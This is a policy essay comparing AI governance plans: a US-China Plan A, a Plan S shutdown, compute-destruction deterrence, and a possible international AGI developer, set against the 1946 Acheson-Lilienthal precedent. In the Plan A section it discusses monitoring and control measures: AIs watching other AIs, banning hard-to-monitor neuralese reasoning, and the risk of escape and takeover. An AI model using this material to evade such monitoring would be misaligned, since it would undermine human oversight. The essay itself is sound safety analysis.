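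During those ten years, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training models. Each government regulates its own companies and can check what the others allow. If this worked, a monitoring-only regime could end the acute risk period without an international body building AI.

### From the deal to superintelligence

The scenario starts in the late 2020s, when AI is close to doing AI research by itself. This could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI rapidly designs a better one. An American president offers China a joint set of rules to prevent this. China accepts, partly because it is losing the race and would gain from a tie.

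Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that he would now have the US regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. Countries with major AI programmes or a role in the chip supply chain would eventually join too.

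Governments would install monitoring devices in declared data centres. This would initially cost less than ten billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Unlike MIRI's draft, Plan A would also require AI companies to publish nearly everything about how they train their models, though customers' conversations would stay private.

*Total research transparency would be nice* describes this openness as the regime's main way of setting its rules. American officials could read how a Chinese company trains its models, Chinese officials could do the same in America, and the two sides could negotiate until their rules matched. Outside researchers could look for dangers that officials had missed. Companies would have less reason to invent more powerful or safer methods, because competitors could copy them at once, so governments would have to subsidise safety research.

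Openness also helps covert projects. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, gives rough estimates for three levels of it:

| What companies reveal | Share of AI progress that a covert project could use | Share of safety-relevant information that reaches the wider world |
|---|---|---|
| Almost all training code and methods | 38% | 90% |
| Reports from isolated auditors | 24% | 40% |
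| Little more than an occasional yes or no from isolated auditors | 7% | 0% |

Plan A relies on the most open of these arrangements. It argues that judging what is safe is the hardest part of a slowdown and shouldn't be left to a small group working in secret.

Inspectors can monitor chips, but published methods can spread anywhere, so regulators would hold back improvements in methods and get most of the growth in capability from added compute. Extra compute would also let companies use safer designs that are less efficient. For example, a model that reasoned in internal numbers instead of written steps, known as neuralese, might be more efficient but would be much harder to monitor. Both countries could ban neuralese and use more compute to reach the same capability without it. The extra compute that a safer design needs is called a safety tax.

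In the scenario, the world's AI compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then by 26–100% a year from 2034 to 2040. The two governments raise a shared capability ceiling at the same time and rate. Around 2035 they pause at "top-expert-dominating AI", which matches the best human experts but is faster and cheaper.

During this pause, safety would depend mainly on containing the AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, it would run in guarded data centres while AI systems from other companies and countries watched everything it did and reported anything suspicious to people. Such measures would not contain a superintelligence, so the ceiling would stay in place while billions of expert-level AIs worked on alignment.

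The deal would have to survive an economic upheaval that no arms control treaty has faced. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans would have paid jobs, and governments would be using tradable compute permits to hold economic growth to one doubling a year.

Around 2040, once everyone is very confident that the AI is aligned, governments give it the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while human leaders continue to make policy. Superintelligence follows soon after in the story, but if researchers have not solved alignment by then, Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely.

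### The authors' own odds

Plan A puts the chance that it or something like it happens at 5–20%. Friedman reports a slightly lower range, 3–15%, for Plan A itself, and Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it, according to Lawfare's *Scaling Laws*. Even if governments adopt the plan, Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe. He calls this "playing Russian roulette with everyone" but thinks every alternative is worse. Combining his 15% with the 5–20% range gives about a 4–17% chance that the world adopts something like Plan A and avoids catastrophe.

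The deal itself has roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Lifland puts the chance at 35–40% for the first five years, so a deal that got through them would have only a 13–20% chance of either happening in the next five. The ten-year estimate evidently assumes that the deal becomes more stable over time, since it would be 58–64% if the risk stayed constant.

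*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* is more optimistic. Its author estimates a 95% chance of a great future if governments carry out the plan well for ten years, compared with 50% for a crude ten-year cap on compute and 20% for no slowdown. But the 95% seems to assume that the deal holds. The author also sees a 20% risk that a covert project overtakes the legal ones, or comes close enough to force them to act.

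### If the deal breaks after three years

The table shows what would be left if governments adopted either Plan A or the shutdown in Plan S in 2030 and the deal broke at the start of 2033.

| | Plan A | Plan S |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | About 100 times as much as in 2030, unless governments destroy it | About as much as in 2030, if the shutdown covered chip production |
| Methods | Three years of published research, including techniques that companies were not allowed to use | Few new ones, if the shutdown covered research |
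| Alignment research | Three years of work with steadily better AI | Three years of work with the AI of 2030 |
| Who could race | More companies and countries, with China much closer to the US | Mainly the leaders of 2030 |

Lifland prefers Plan A mainly because of the alignment research, but some of that research would be useful only while the deal lasted. A company in a race would use a safety method that didn't put it at a disadvantage, but it would probably drop one that put it at a large disadvantage as soon as its rivals did. Ten years of work on models with readable reasoning might be of little use if everyone switched to neuralese in the first month after the deal ended.

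Plan S also has a weakness, because a ban on training does not stop chip production. If factories kept making chips during the shutdown and the shutdown then broke down, there would be much of the extra compute expected under Plan A, but not the research that was supposed to justify it. The case for Plan S is therefore much stronger if the plan also limits chip production.

Plan S is also simpler. Its rule is roughly that nobody trains a new frontier model until there is a very strong consensus that doing so is a good idea. Under Plan A, regulators would have to decide repeatedly whether the next increase was safe, while companies and much of the economy waited for approval. If they approved ten increases and each had a 2% chance of being a catastrophic mistake, the total risk would be about 18%, more than Kokotajlo allows for the whole plan. Lifland accepts that scaling too fast by misjudgement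 is more likely under Plan A. Plan S is also meant to end in superintelligence, so it only postpones such judgements, but regulators would have years to prepare for them.

One critic imagines that a misjudgement might begin when an Indian company publishes a paper about training data that make its AI smoother to use, and the lenient Indian regulator approves. Some academics feel that the model has also become smarter, though it scores no higher on the usual benchmarks. American officials would like to object, but they have little evidence and are busy answering Chinese and Indian complaints about American companies, so the limit may have risen without anyone deciding to raise it.

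Nate Soares also thinks Plan A would probably fail as written. In a reaction quoted in thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he predicts that people working with AI on alignment would settle on wrong answers, when the honest conclusion would be to back off. But he thinks the attempt could produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S. They would then start the shutdown with far more chips in the world than if they had chosen it at the outset.

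### How fast a runaway could be

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks those chips could make a breakdown much more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with wooden towers for studying the fire.

Davidson starts from the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If compute has grown by a factor of C, the explosion is faster by a factor of

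5^(log₁₀ C).

Compute grows about 100-fold by the start of 2033 and about 100-fold again by 2040. An explosion would therefore be 5² = 25 times as fast in 2033 as in 2030, and 5⁴ = 625 times as fast in 2040, which Davidson rounds to 600. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The 2040 figure depends heavily on how quickly compute grows after 2033. Davidson uses the middle of the scenario's range, and the ends of that range give speed-ups of about 240 and 1,600.

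A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that some steps take time however many chips a company has. An experiment that needs a week to show a result, for example, will still need a week with more compute. If a tenth of the year's work cannot be sped up and the rest speeds up as Davidson describes, the explosion would take about 50 days in 2033 and about 37 days in 2040. The objection is a good reason to doubt the factor of 600, but 37 days is still very little time for two hostile governments to work out what is happening and agree on a response.

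Compute is only part of the problem, because companies would also have to publish new methods, even those regulators thought too dangerous to use. A company that broke the rules could then adopt years of forbidden improvements almost at once. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to try this, and each might fear that another was about to start and decide to go first.

How much this objection matters depends on how dangerous the race would have been without a deal. Davidson says that if an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented any explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, Plan A could supply the missing compute and raise the risk a lot. So the objection should worry people who are optimistic about the default path more than people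 like Soares, who expect the race to end in disaster even if it isn't sped up.

### Would anyone destroy the data centres?

To prevent this, Plan A provides for destroying new compute after a breakdown, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The US would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. Each side would have a kill switch that withholds encrypted messages the rival's chips regularly need.

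The US could not easily defend its data centres in Mongolia, but its staff could wreck them before Chinese troops arrived. China could do the same to its data centres in Canada. Each country would then rely on a reserve of chips in "cold storage", sized roughly in proportion to what it owned before the deal. In the scenario, the US has 35% of the world's compute by 2040 and China has 20%, but the US holds 80% of the reserves and China holds 8%. If the deal broke down, the US would therefore regain most of its old lead in chips, though China would keep what it had learned about algorithms and probably about making chips.

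Canadian voters might not agree to host thousands of Chinese data centres if Canada is chosen because the US could easily attack it. thezvi reports this objection but thinks large enough economic benefits could overcome it. But the plan has to work in a crisis, and Davidson doubts that it would.

He questions whether governments could detect a breach and respond within days, but he worries most that they would choose not to. In nuclear deterrence, Russia doesn't attack the US because it expects the US to strike back. By the same logic, China would be discouraged from destroying American data centres because the US would then destroy China's. If the US broke the deal, China could destroy American compute and lose its own, or keep its compute and join the race. Destroying American compute would not even improve China's chance of winning, because the US has the advantage in reserves.

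China's leaders would therefore have to fear the race itself more than they feared the cost of stopping it. Let r be the chance of catastrophe if both countries race, d the chance if they destroy their compute, L the loss from a catastrophe, and K the cost of the destruction. Carrying out the threat makes sense only if

(r − d)L > K.

If K is a tenth of L, destroying the compute is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than ten percentage points. K would be modest in the first year or two but enormous by the late 2030s, because governments would then have to destroy chip factories and robots as well as data centres to stop the cheater from quickly rebuilding. Davidson thinks this would amount to most of the physical economy. He notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger pressure against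 a decision to destroy so much.

The danger of a race would also grow, because the explosion would be faster, so the threat could still be rational. But a leader who doubted the danger, or spent a few days thinking, might not act in time. A rival who expected that hesitation would have less reason to keep the deal.

More countries would complicate matters further. If Europe caught up, it could not put all its data centres within reach of both the US and China. Some would be near China, and the US would have to rely on China to destroy them if Europe broke the rules.

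As one possible fix, Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres of any country that broke the treaty, without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then wreck the world economy. Even a 1% chance of a false alarm each year would add up to nearly 10% over a decade. Governments would also be trusting AI with this decision while they were still trying to establish whether they could trust it.

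*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* answers some of this, though it does not mention Davidson. It agrees that extra compute could easily leave the world worse off than if there had been no slowdown, and argues that the best protection is to put the data centres close to the rival's territory. The owner would then have a strong reason to destroy them itself and leave, so nobody would have to bomb them. If they were far away, the two countries might fight over them, one side might manage to defend its own, or both might decide that destroying them was too much trouble. The reserves could also include many specialised chips that can run only certain safe models. People would then keep some of the benefits of AI after a breakdown, which would reduce K.

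This answer is good when both sides can see that the deal is ending, but less convincing when one side has quietly gone ahead and the other must decide whether to give up much of its own economy in response. *Five counterintuitive insights* assumes that both countries would prefer the old status quo to a race, and Davidson questions whether they would.

### Holding hardware fixed instead

Davidson would rather remove the need for such a threat. Under his alternative, governments would ban new AI chips and factories at first and raise capability slowly through better software. If the deal broke down, nobody would have thousands of times more compute than before, so a runaway would be slower and each country would have less reason to strike first.

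He admits two large drawbacks. The first is that safer designs often need more compute, so companies with a fixed stock of chips might have to turn to neuralese sooner, while their AI assistants were still fairly weak. The second is that software leaks. Governments could reduce the leakage through better security and favour methods that work only at large scale or only on the special chips of legal projects.

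In Plan A, compute grows about 10,000-fold in ten years. To gain as much from software alone, developers would have to become about 2.5 times as efficient each year. Most estimates of recent algorithmic progress are higher than that, some much higher, so under this alternative regulators would still have to restrain research, though to a different speed.

A covert project would also benefit. The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. If hardware stayed fixed and every new method leaked, the project would have the same software as everyone else and a two-hundredth of the chips. With software improving 2.5-fold a year, it would be about six years behind the legal developers. Under Plan A, its lag would keep growing as the legal developers added compute, unless much better methods reached it. The choice is whether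 to make a breakdown or a covert project more dangerous. Plan A considers a breakdown more likely, which favours Davidson's side of the argument more than its own.

A reader who commented at Forethought thinks software scaling is clearly worse, because it is less predictable and harder to govern. Someone might unexpectedly discover a kind of AI that learns from far less data, whereas a large build-out of data centres can't happen by accident. Officials in Washington and Beijing would also have to argue over which research was acceptable. Both points are fair, but they also apply to Plan A, since its regulators would have to judge new methods too.

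Davidson's best argument is that starting with software is easier to reverse. Governments could add chips later if neuralese proved impossible to align. If they started with hardware and then lost faith in mutual destruction, they would have to demolish valuable data centres and factories in peacetime, over the objections of everyone who profited from them. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer overall and remains sympathetic to Plan A. But as long as nobody knows whether governments would carry out the threat, it seems wiser not to build the compute that makes it necessary.

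### Whose success would it be?

Companies might not still be doing the building. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that a government that truly believed in superintelligence would take over the AI companies, and that the US already has the legal powers to do so. Inspectors could visit a state laboratory as easily as a private one, but officials might be much less willing to publish its research, especially if the armed forces were using it. That would matter because Plan A depends more on publication than on private ownership.

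Whether states or companies ran the laboratories, inspectors could only give them time and make it practical to be cautious. A company cannot put much extra time and money into safety unless its rivals do the same, and inspections would give it reason to believe that they are. *Five counterintuitive insights* estimates that a crude cap on compute raises the chance of a great future from 20% to 50%, and that managing the slowdown well raises it to 95%. These are one supporter's guesses, but if they are roughly right, holding AI back accounts for 30 of the 75 percentage points gained, and the other 45 depend on how developers, safety researchers and regulators use the time.

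The developers would also build the aligned AI that ends the acute risk period. In the scenario, the world becomes safe when this AI takes over the powers that a reckless leader could misuse. Inspections could then stop without bringing back the danger, so Plan A would meet the standard of independence. That result would depend on the AI deserving to be trusted with those powers, and inspections could not make up for an AI that didn't.

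If the developers failed, Plan A would become an indefinite pause just below superintelligence. The world would then have about 10,000 times as much compute as in 2030, and the inspectors would have to enforce the limit against governments whose economies had come to depend on that compute.

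## Could the regime hand over to an international developer?

Plan A leaves rival companies and governments to develop increasingly capable AI, so inspectors have to judge every increase in capability while much of the economy waits for their decision. With an international developer, inspectors could enforce the simpler rule that nobody else may build such AI.

The first full argument for such a body was a response to the atomic bomb. In January 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson, the US Under Secretary of State, asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, describes how the consultants started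 by looking for a way to make inspection work. After about seven weeks, they unanimously concluded that inspection could not provide security by itself.

### Why inspectors were not enough in 1946

The rejected scheme would have let countries run their own uranium mines and reactors as long as they promised not to make bombs, with inspectors checking that they kept the promise. But most of the work that leads to a power station also leads to a bomb, and an inspector looking at a reactor could not tell what its owner meant to do with the plutonium. Each government would therefore suspect the others, and that suspicion would give it a reason to start a secret project.

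The consultants also thought that inspectors who built nothing themselves would soon know too little to catch violations. Atomic technology was changing fast, and inspectors could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. The inspecting agency would have to be at least as inventive as anyone trying to evade it.

Good scientists would not want to be inspectors either. Barnard and colleagues call the inspectors' motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". They cite an estimate that a single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to question people of every rank and track where scientists, probably including students, worked.

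They still considered inspection vital, but wanted to give inspectors much less to do. They therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international agency that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. It would also be the only body allowed to research atomic explosives. Countries could do safer work, such as most research, under licence.

Inspectors would then no longer have to guess at anyone's intentions. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argues that if a country opened a uranium mine, the mine itself would be a "red light", whatever the country said it was for. The Authority would also spread its plants around the world. A government that seized the plants on its territory would reveal its intentions, and other countries would still have plants on their own territory to respond with.

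### The Baruch Plan

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added a rule that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment for violations. The US would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones before discussing controls. He also refused to give up the veto. In December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. Soviet physicists had started their first reactor days before the commission's vote, and in August 1949 they tested a bomb.

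The Baruch Plan is therefore weak evidence about whether an international developer would have worked, since nobody founded one. The plan failed because the US and the Soviet Union could not agree on the handover. The consultants had recommended a transition in stages, with control of raw materials first and the secrets of bomb construction last. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* assured American readers that if the plan collapsed at any stage, the US would still be ahead, because the plants would still be on American soil. This gave the US good reason to accept the plan and the Soviet Union good reason to refuse it.

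A handover after a long AI halt might be easier in this respect. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, a much smaller advantage than a monopoly on the bomb. After twenty years in which neither country trained a frontier model, little of that lead might remain. But the two governments could still disagree about who should host the developer and who should disclose their methods first.

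### Which of the reasons apply to AI?

The draft by Scher and colleagues differs somewhat from the scheme the consultants rejected, because it would ban large training runs outright and treat any undeclared cluster of more than 16 H100s as a violation, whatever its purpose. That gives inspectors a "red light" without requiring an international owner. The old difficulty remains inside the declared data centres, where the chips that run a chatbot could also train its successor. Plan A is much closer to the rejected scheme, since it lets both rivals continue the dangerous work and relies on each to check the other.

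The argument about expertise is harder to assess. During a halt, the methods that inspectors have to understand would mostly stop changing, at least in legal laboratories. A covert project might invent new ones, though, and an inspectorate with no researchers of its own might not recognise them. But if the inspectorate looked for the efficient learning algorithm that Byrnes fears, so that it would know what to watch for, it might succeed, and its staff could take the idea home. Anyone who learned the algorithm might need only a gaming chip to use it, whereas a scientist who learned how to enrich uranium in 1946 still needed an enormous plant.

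Worries about recruitment now look exaggerated, because the IAEA has employed nuclear inspectors for decades. AI companies pay far more than international agencies, but a halt would remove many of the companies' most exciting jobs.

Barnard and colleagues thought control was possible because uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, so the Authority had one thing to control. If people could get atomic energy from clay or iron, they wrote, the problem would be vastly harder. They saw no prospect of anyone maintaining nuclear fusion on Earth, but the US exploded a hydrogen bomb six years later. Control of uranium would still have covered hydrogen bombs, because they need an ordinary atomic bomb to set them off. AI chips are the nearest thing to uranium in AI, but a big enough unexpected advance in algorithms would let developers use ordinary computers instead,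 which would make control much harder.

The largest difference is the kind of danger. The consultants argued that dangerous activities would become far less dangerous once an international body carried them out. This was reasonable for plutonium, because they mainly feared that one nation would use it against another. A misaligned superintelligence would threaten everyone, even if the US and China had built it together. Joint development can remove the pressure to hurry, which may be a large part of the risk, but the developer still has to solve the technical problem of alignment.

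### Restraint first, development later

Several modern proposals combine a ban with a joint laboratory. They differ mainly in when the laboratory starts work.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes creating a global cap on training and an international developer together. Member states would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit Scher and colleagues later chose, and only the consortium could exceed it. *Taking control* (2023), which Miotti wrote with Akash Wasil, argues that the cap would let the consortium study how to control powerful AI without being drawn into a race.

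MAGIC's researchers would first try to match the capabilities of GPT-4-level models, which were the frontier in 2023, using designs that people could understand and prove safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly move on to more capable models, but they would stop and wait for new evidence if they couldn't prove a design safe. The first products would be narrow scientific tools, perhaps for medicine, and the consortium would share the results among its members.

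The developer's computers would have no internet connection, and its scientists would see only their own part of the work. They could go to prison for revealing secrets and would have to promise not to work on similar projects after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest basing the developer in Singapore, which has good relations with both the US and China. They admit that this secrecy could slow safety research, and that a network of fewer than ten laboratories might produce more varied ideas but would be harder to guard.

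They do not discuss whether governments would agree to any of this, but they imagine the US and a few other countries starting with national moratoriums, which could become the basis for a treaty. So even under this plan, there would probably be some restraint before the international developer was set up.

*A Narrow Path*, which Miotti and others published in 2024, separates the steps more clearly. It has three phases:

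- Safety: countries pass laws that should stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would ban AI that improves other AI or can escape from the computers it runs on, and limit how generally capable any system may be.
- Stability: a treaty creates an international commission, a tribunal and a joint laboratory called GUARD, so that the restrictions survive quarrels between countries.
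- Flourishing: researchers develop a proper science of intelligence, including ways to measure it, and use this to build transformative AI that stays under human control.

The 20 years are meant to be enough for the later phases, but they may not be. Some readers doubt that governments could stop people from developing better algorithms by monitoring large data centres. Another reader would add a phase for making people more intelligent.

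Scher and colleagues consider a joint global project as an alternative to a halt and reject it for now, because nobody, including an international body, would know how to align advanced AI. But they also include a cautious global project under international monitoring among their suggested conditions for lifting the limits. They seem to think such a project is a sensible way to build superintelligence once alignment research is mature, but a poor substitute for that research. Their draft agreement contains no article that would create such a project.

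### A handover in 2050

Suppose an agreement like this begins in 2030, and in 2050 the US and China decide to hand over to an international developer.

The regime might hand over to an international developer because researchers have solved alignment to everyone's satisfaction, in which case the developer would mainly have to apply known methods with great care. It might also hand over because alignment research has stalled without stronger models to study. The developer would then have to discover the methods that make its own work safe. The same treaty could cover both situations, but the second is far more dangerous.

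The mandate would probably need a new charter. The draft agreement allows exceptions to the training limit, but giving one organisation a monopoly on superintelligence goes well beyond that. National parliaments would expect to vote on the charter. It would have to settle who appoints the leadership, how members share the benefits, and what the developer must show before each larger training run.

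It could also fix the order of events. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) suggests that the Authority might have to certify that it controlled raw materials before doing certain other work. Similarly, inspectors could have to certify that they had accounted for nearly all AI chips before the developer started its first large run. Otherwise the developer might reveal valuable methods while somebody still had the hardware to misuse them.

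Staff would be harder to find after a long halt. If 5% of the 5,000 or so technical staff at today's leading companies left the profession each year, about 1,800 would remain after 20 years. If 10% left each year, about 600 would remain. Many of those would be close to retirement, and none would have trained a frontier model recently. The developer would have to train a new generation, which would spread skills that had faded during the halt.

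Chips would be easier, at least to begin with. On the usual assumption that each H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, about 12,000 of them could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, and a single declared data centre could hold that many. If superintelligence took 10²⁹ FLOP, the number invented earlier, a one-year training run would need about 3.2 million H100s. Chips wear out, so the members would have to keep factories running throughout the halt or rebuild them for the handover.

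The developer could start from the best models that predate the agreement, though it would have to buy or license them from their owners. Or it could rebuild the same capability with safer designs, as Hausenloy and colleagues propose. This would be slower, but the developer would at least understand what it was scaling up.

Everyone else would stay under the old limits, including the restrictions on research. Those limits might have to get stricter. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that if a method for getting the same capability from a smaller model leaked, it could make the largest existing models much more capable. The developer could share cures and materials fairly safely, but it would have to be much more careful about letting outsiders use its models, because they could train their own models on the answers.

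### A state that says no

Either government could stop the handover by refusing to sign. It might expect to lose influence in the new body or distrust the other side's motives for starting the handover. The limits would remain in force after a refusal, so refusing would not be a disaster in itself, but the regime would still lack an exit strategy.

Negotiating the charter at the start would help, because in 2030 neither government would know who would be ahead in 2050. Both would therefore have a reason to accept fair rules on shares, sites and votes. But nothing could force them to keep the bargain twenty years later. A government that no longer liked the bargain could withdraw, or keep arguing that the conditions had not been met.

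Other countries might also lose patience and found a developer without the state that refused. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development (2025)* describes how countries it calls bridge powers could pool data and computing infrastructure to reach the AI frontier and perhaps move beyond it. The developer would be international in the sense that several states would own it. But the plan is meant for competing at the frontier, and without a cap that bound the US and China, it would add another competitor to the race.

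### A rush during the transition

The handover would bring together the people, chips and methods that the regime had spent years keeping apart. A government with a secret project would have a reason to finish it first, knowing that the developer would soon make it pointless. A government without one might start one in case the other side was using the developer as cover.

Even a fairly short period of higher risk could do a lot of damage. Suppose the regime has a 1% chance of failing in a normal year and a 5% chance in each of the five years that the handover takes. Its chance of failing during the handover is then 23%, about the same as over 25 normal years. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that a government should not start a handover merely because it is tired of waiting.

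Leaks would also matter more than they did in 1946. Acheson's committee thought the first disclosures might shorten a well-equipped country's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year, which would still have left at least four years of work. A finished AI model is a file that could be copied in hours. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which an ordinary one-gigabit connection could carry in under five hours. Cutting the laboratory off from the internet would prevent this, but a member of staff could still walk out with a drive. The thief would need chips to run the model, so inspections elsewhere would have to continue without a break.

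### A successor with too much power

If the developer succeeded, whoever controlled it would control a superintelligence. That might be a council of two governments, with everyone else relying on their goodwill, or in practice the few engineers with access to the system. Hausenloy and colleagues want all members to share the benefits fairly, but members might be unable to enforce such a promise against a developer that could by then be stronger than all of them.

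The 1946 idea of spreading nuclear plants between countries would offer less protection if applied to AI. A country that seized an enrichment plant would still need months to turn the material into weapons, which would give its rivals time to respond. It might be able to use a seized superintelligence the same day. Keeping copies in several countries would help only if the copies were equally capable and their owners noticed the seizure in time.

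The consultants wanted the same agency to develop atomic energy and inspect everyone else, because they thought inspectors needed experience of development. With AI, it seems better to keep the inspectorate separate. A combined agency would have to judge its own safety evidence, and nobody else could order it to stop. Inspectors could get the experience by working in the developer's laboratories while answering to a different organisation. States could also hold keys that the developer's chips needed to keep running, so that any of several governments could halt its work. These measures might restrain the developer while it was still training its systems, but probably not after it had finished.

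### Alignment would still be unsolved

An international developer that started before alignment was solved would face the same problem as OpenAI or DeepSeek, though it would have more time and perhaps more caution, which might help. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a project run by the US government alone, but many of its recommendations would suit an international one. They include a board of technical experts with the legal power to refuse a new training run, and a risk team separate from the people who manage the risks. Most importantly, the leaders should stay willing to abandon the goal of building AGI quickly if the evidence shows they can't build it safely.

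Hastings-Woodhouse would also have the technical staff report to their leaders whenever effective compute, which counts better methods as extra computing power, had grown by a set factor. In the companies' own frameworks at the time, OpenAI ran evaluations at every doubling, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. A developer going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁹ FLOP would stop 17 times under OpenAI's rule, nine under Anthropic's and seven under Google DeepMind's. Smaller steps make it more likely that evaluations catch a dangerous ability while it is still weak, but they also give an impatient board more chances to approve something without proper scrutiny.

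An international developer would have to report bad news quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse's model is the American CRITIC system, which in its first year cut the time for urgent intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But the developer would have to warn two rival governments at once, and each might suspect that the other had heard first.

An international developer would probably find it hard to stop too. As a monopoly, it wouldn't have to worry about competitors the way a company that pauses does, but its members would have waited decades for cures and wealth, and its staff's careers would depend on building the next model. MAGIC's rule is to stop when it can't prove a system safe. If it never found a proof, obeying the rule would mean halting development indefinitely and becoming a well-funded research institute.

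### At the start or later?

There are good arguments for founding the developer on the first day. Smaller countries would have a better reason to join an agreement that offered them a share in it. Inspectors could learn from its skilled staff, and the knowledge needed for a careful handover would not be lost when the people who now have it retire. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* takes this approach, since a single protocol could set up both an agency to monitor compliance and a laboratory for joint research.

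But some people who support a cap on compute oppose any exemption. They argue that if the cap is low enough that exceeding it is plainly safe, other countries will want to exceed it for their own important projects, and if the cap is higher than that, exceeding it is dangerous for an international laboratory too. The developer could reply that it would take smaller steps and stronger precautions than anyone else. Those measures would reduce the danger, but they don't answer the objection if nobody can yet tell which step would be fatal.

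Founding the developer later avoids that risk during the years when alignment research is weakest. It also lets governments impose a halt without first agreeing on how to run a laboratory together, which could take longer than they have. But they would have to negotiate a second time, perhaps decades later and under different leaders.

A compromise seems better than either. Governments could found the institution at the start but hold it to the same training limits as everyone else. Its researchers would study existing models, improve the inspectors' tools and train successors. The charter would set out how the two governments could later let it exceed the limits. Like any laboratory, the institution would lobby for that permission, so it should not make the decision itself. This arrangement would keep most of the expertise that the 1946 consultants cared about. But it would not produce stronger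 models for alignment research, and a government that thought such models essential would still want the institution exempted immediately.

### Who would end the danger?

Inspections might be necessary even after the developer had built an aligned superintelligence, because other people could still build a misaligned one. The developer could publish a safe method so cheap and effective that nobody had a reason to use any other, but a careless or malicious group might ignore it. Alternatively, the developer's AI could stop anyone who tried to build a dangerous system, which would make the developer much like Katzke's AI leviathan. If the developer's members accepted neither option, the inspectors would have to stay, with a superintelligence to help them.

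In each case, the lasting protection would come from what the developer built or discovered, but the inspectorate would first have to limit everyone else. Without that limit, the developer would have to race, and international ownership would do little to make it safer. A handover plan gives the inspectors something definite to wait for, and writing it early may make governments more willing to wait too. A treaty can set a date for founding the developer, but it can't ensure that the developer learns to align a superintelligence. If it never did, the US and China would still need inspectors in each other's data centres, and the developer would need inspecting as well.
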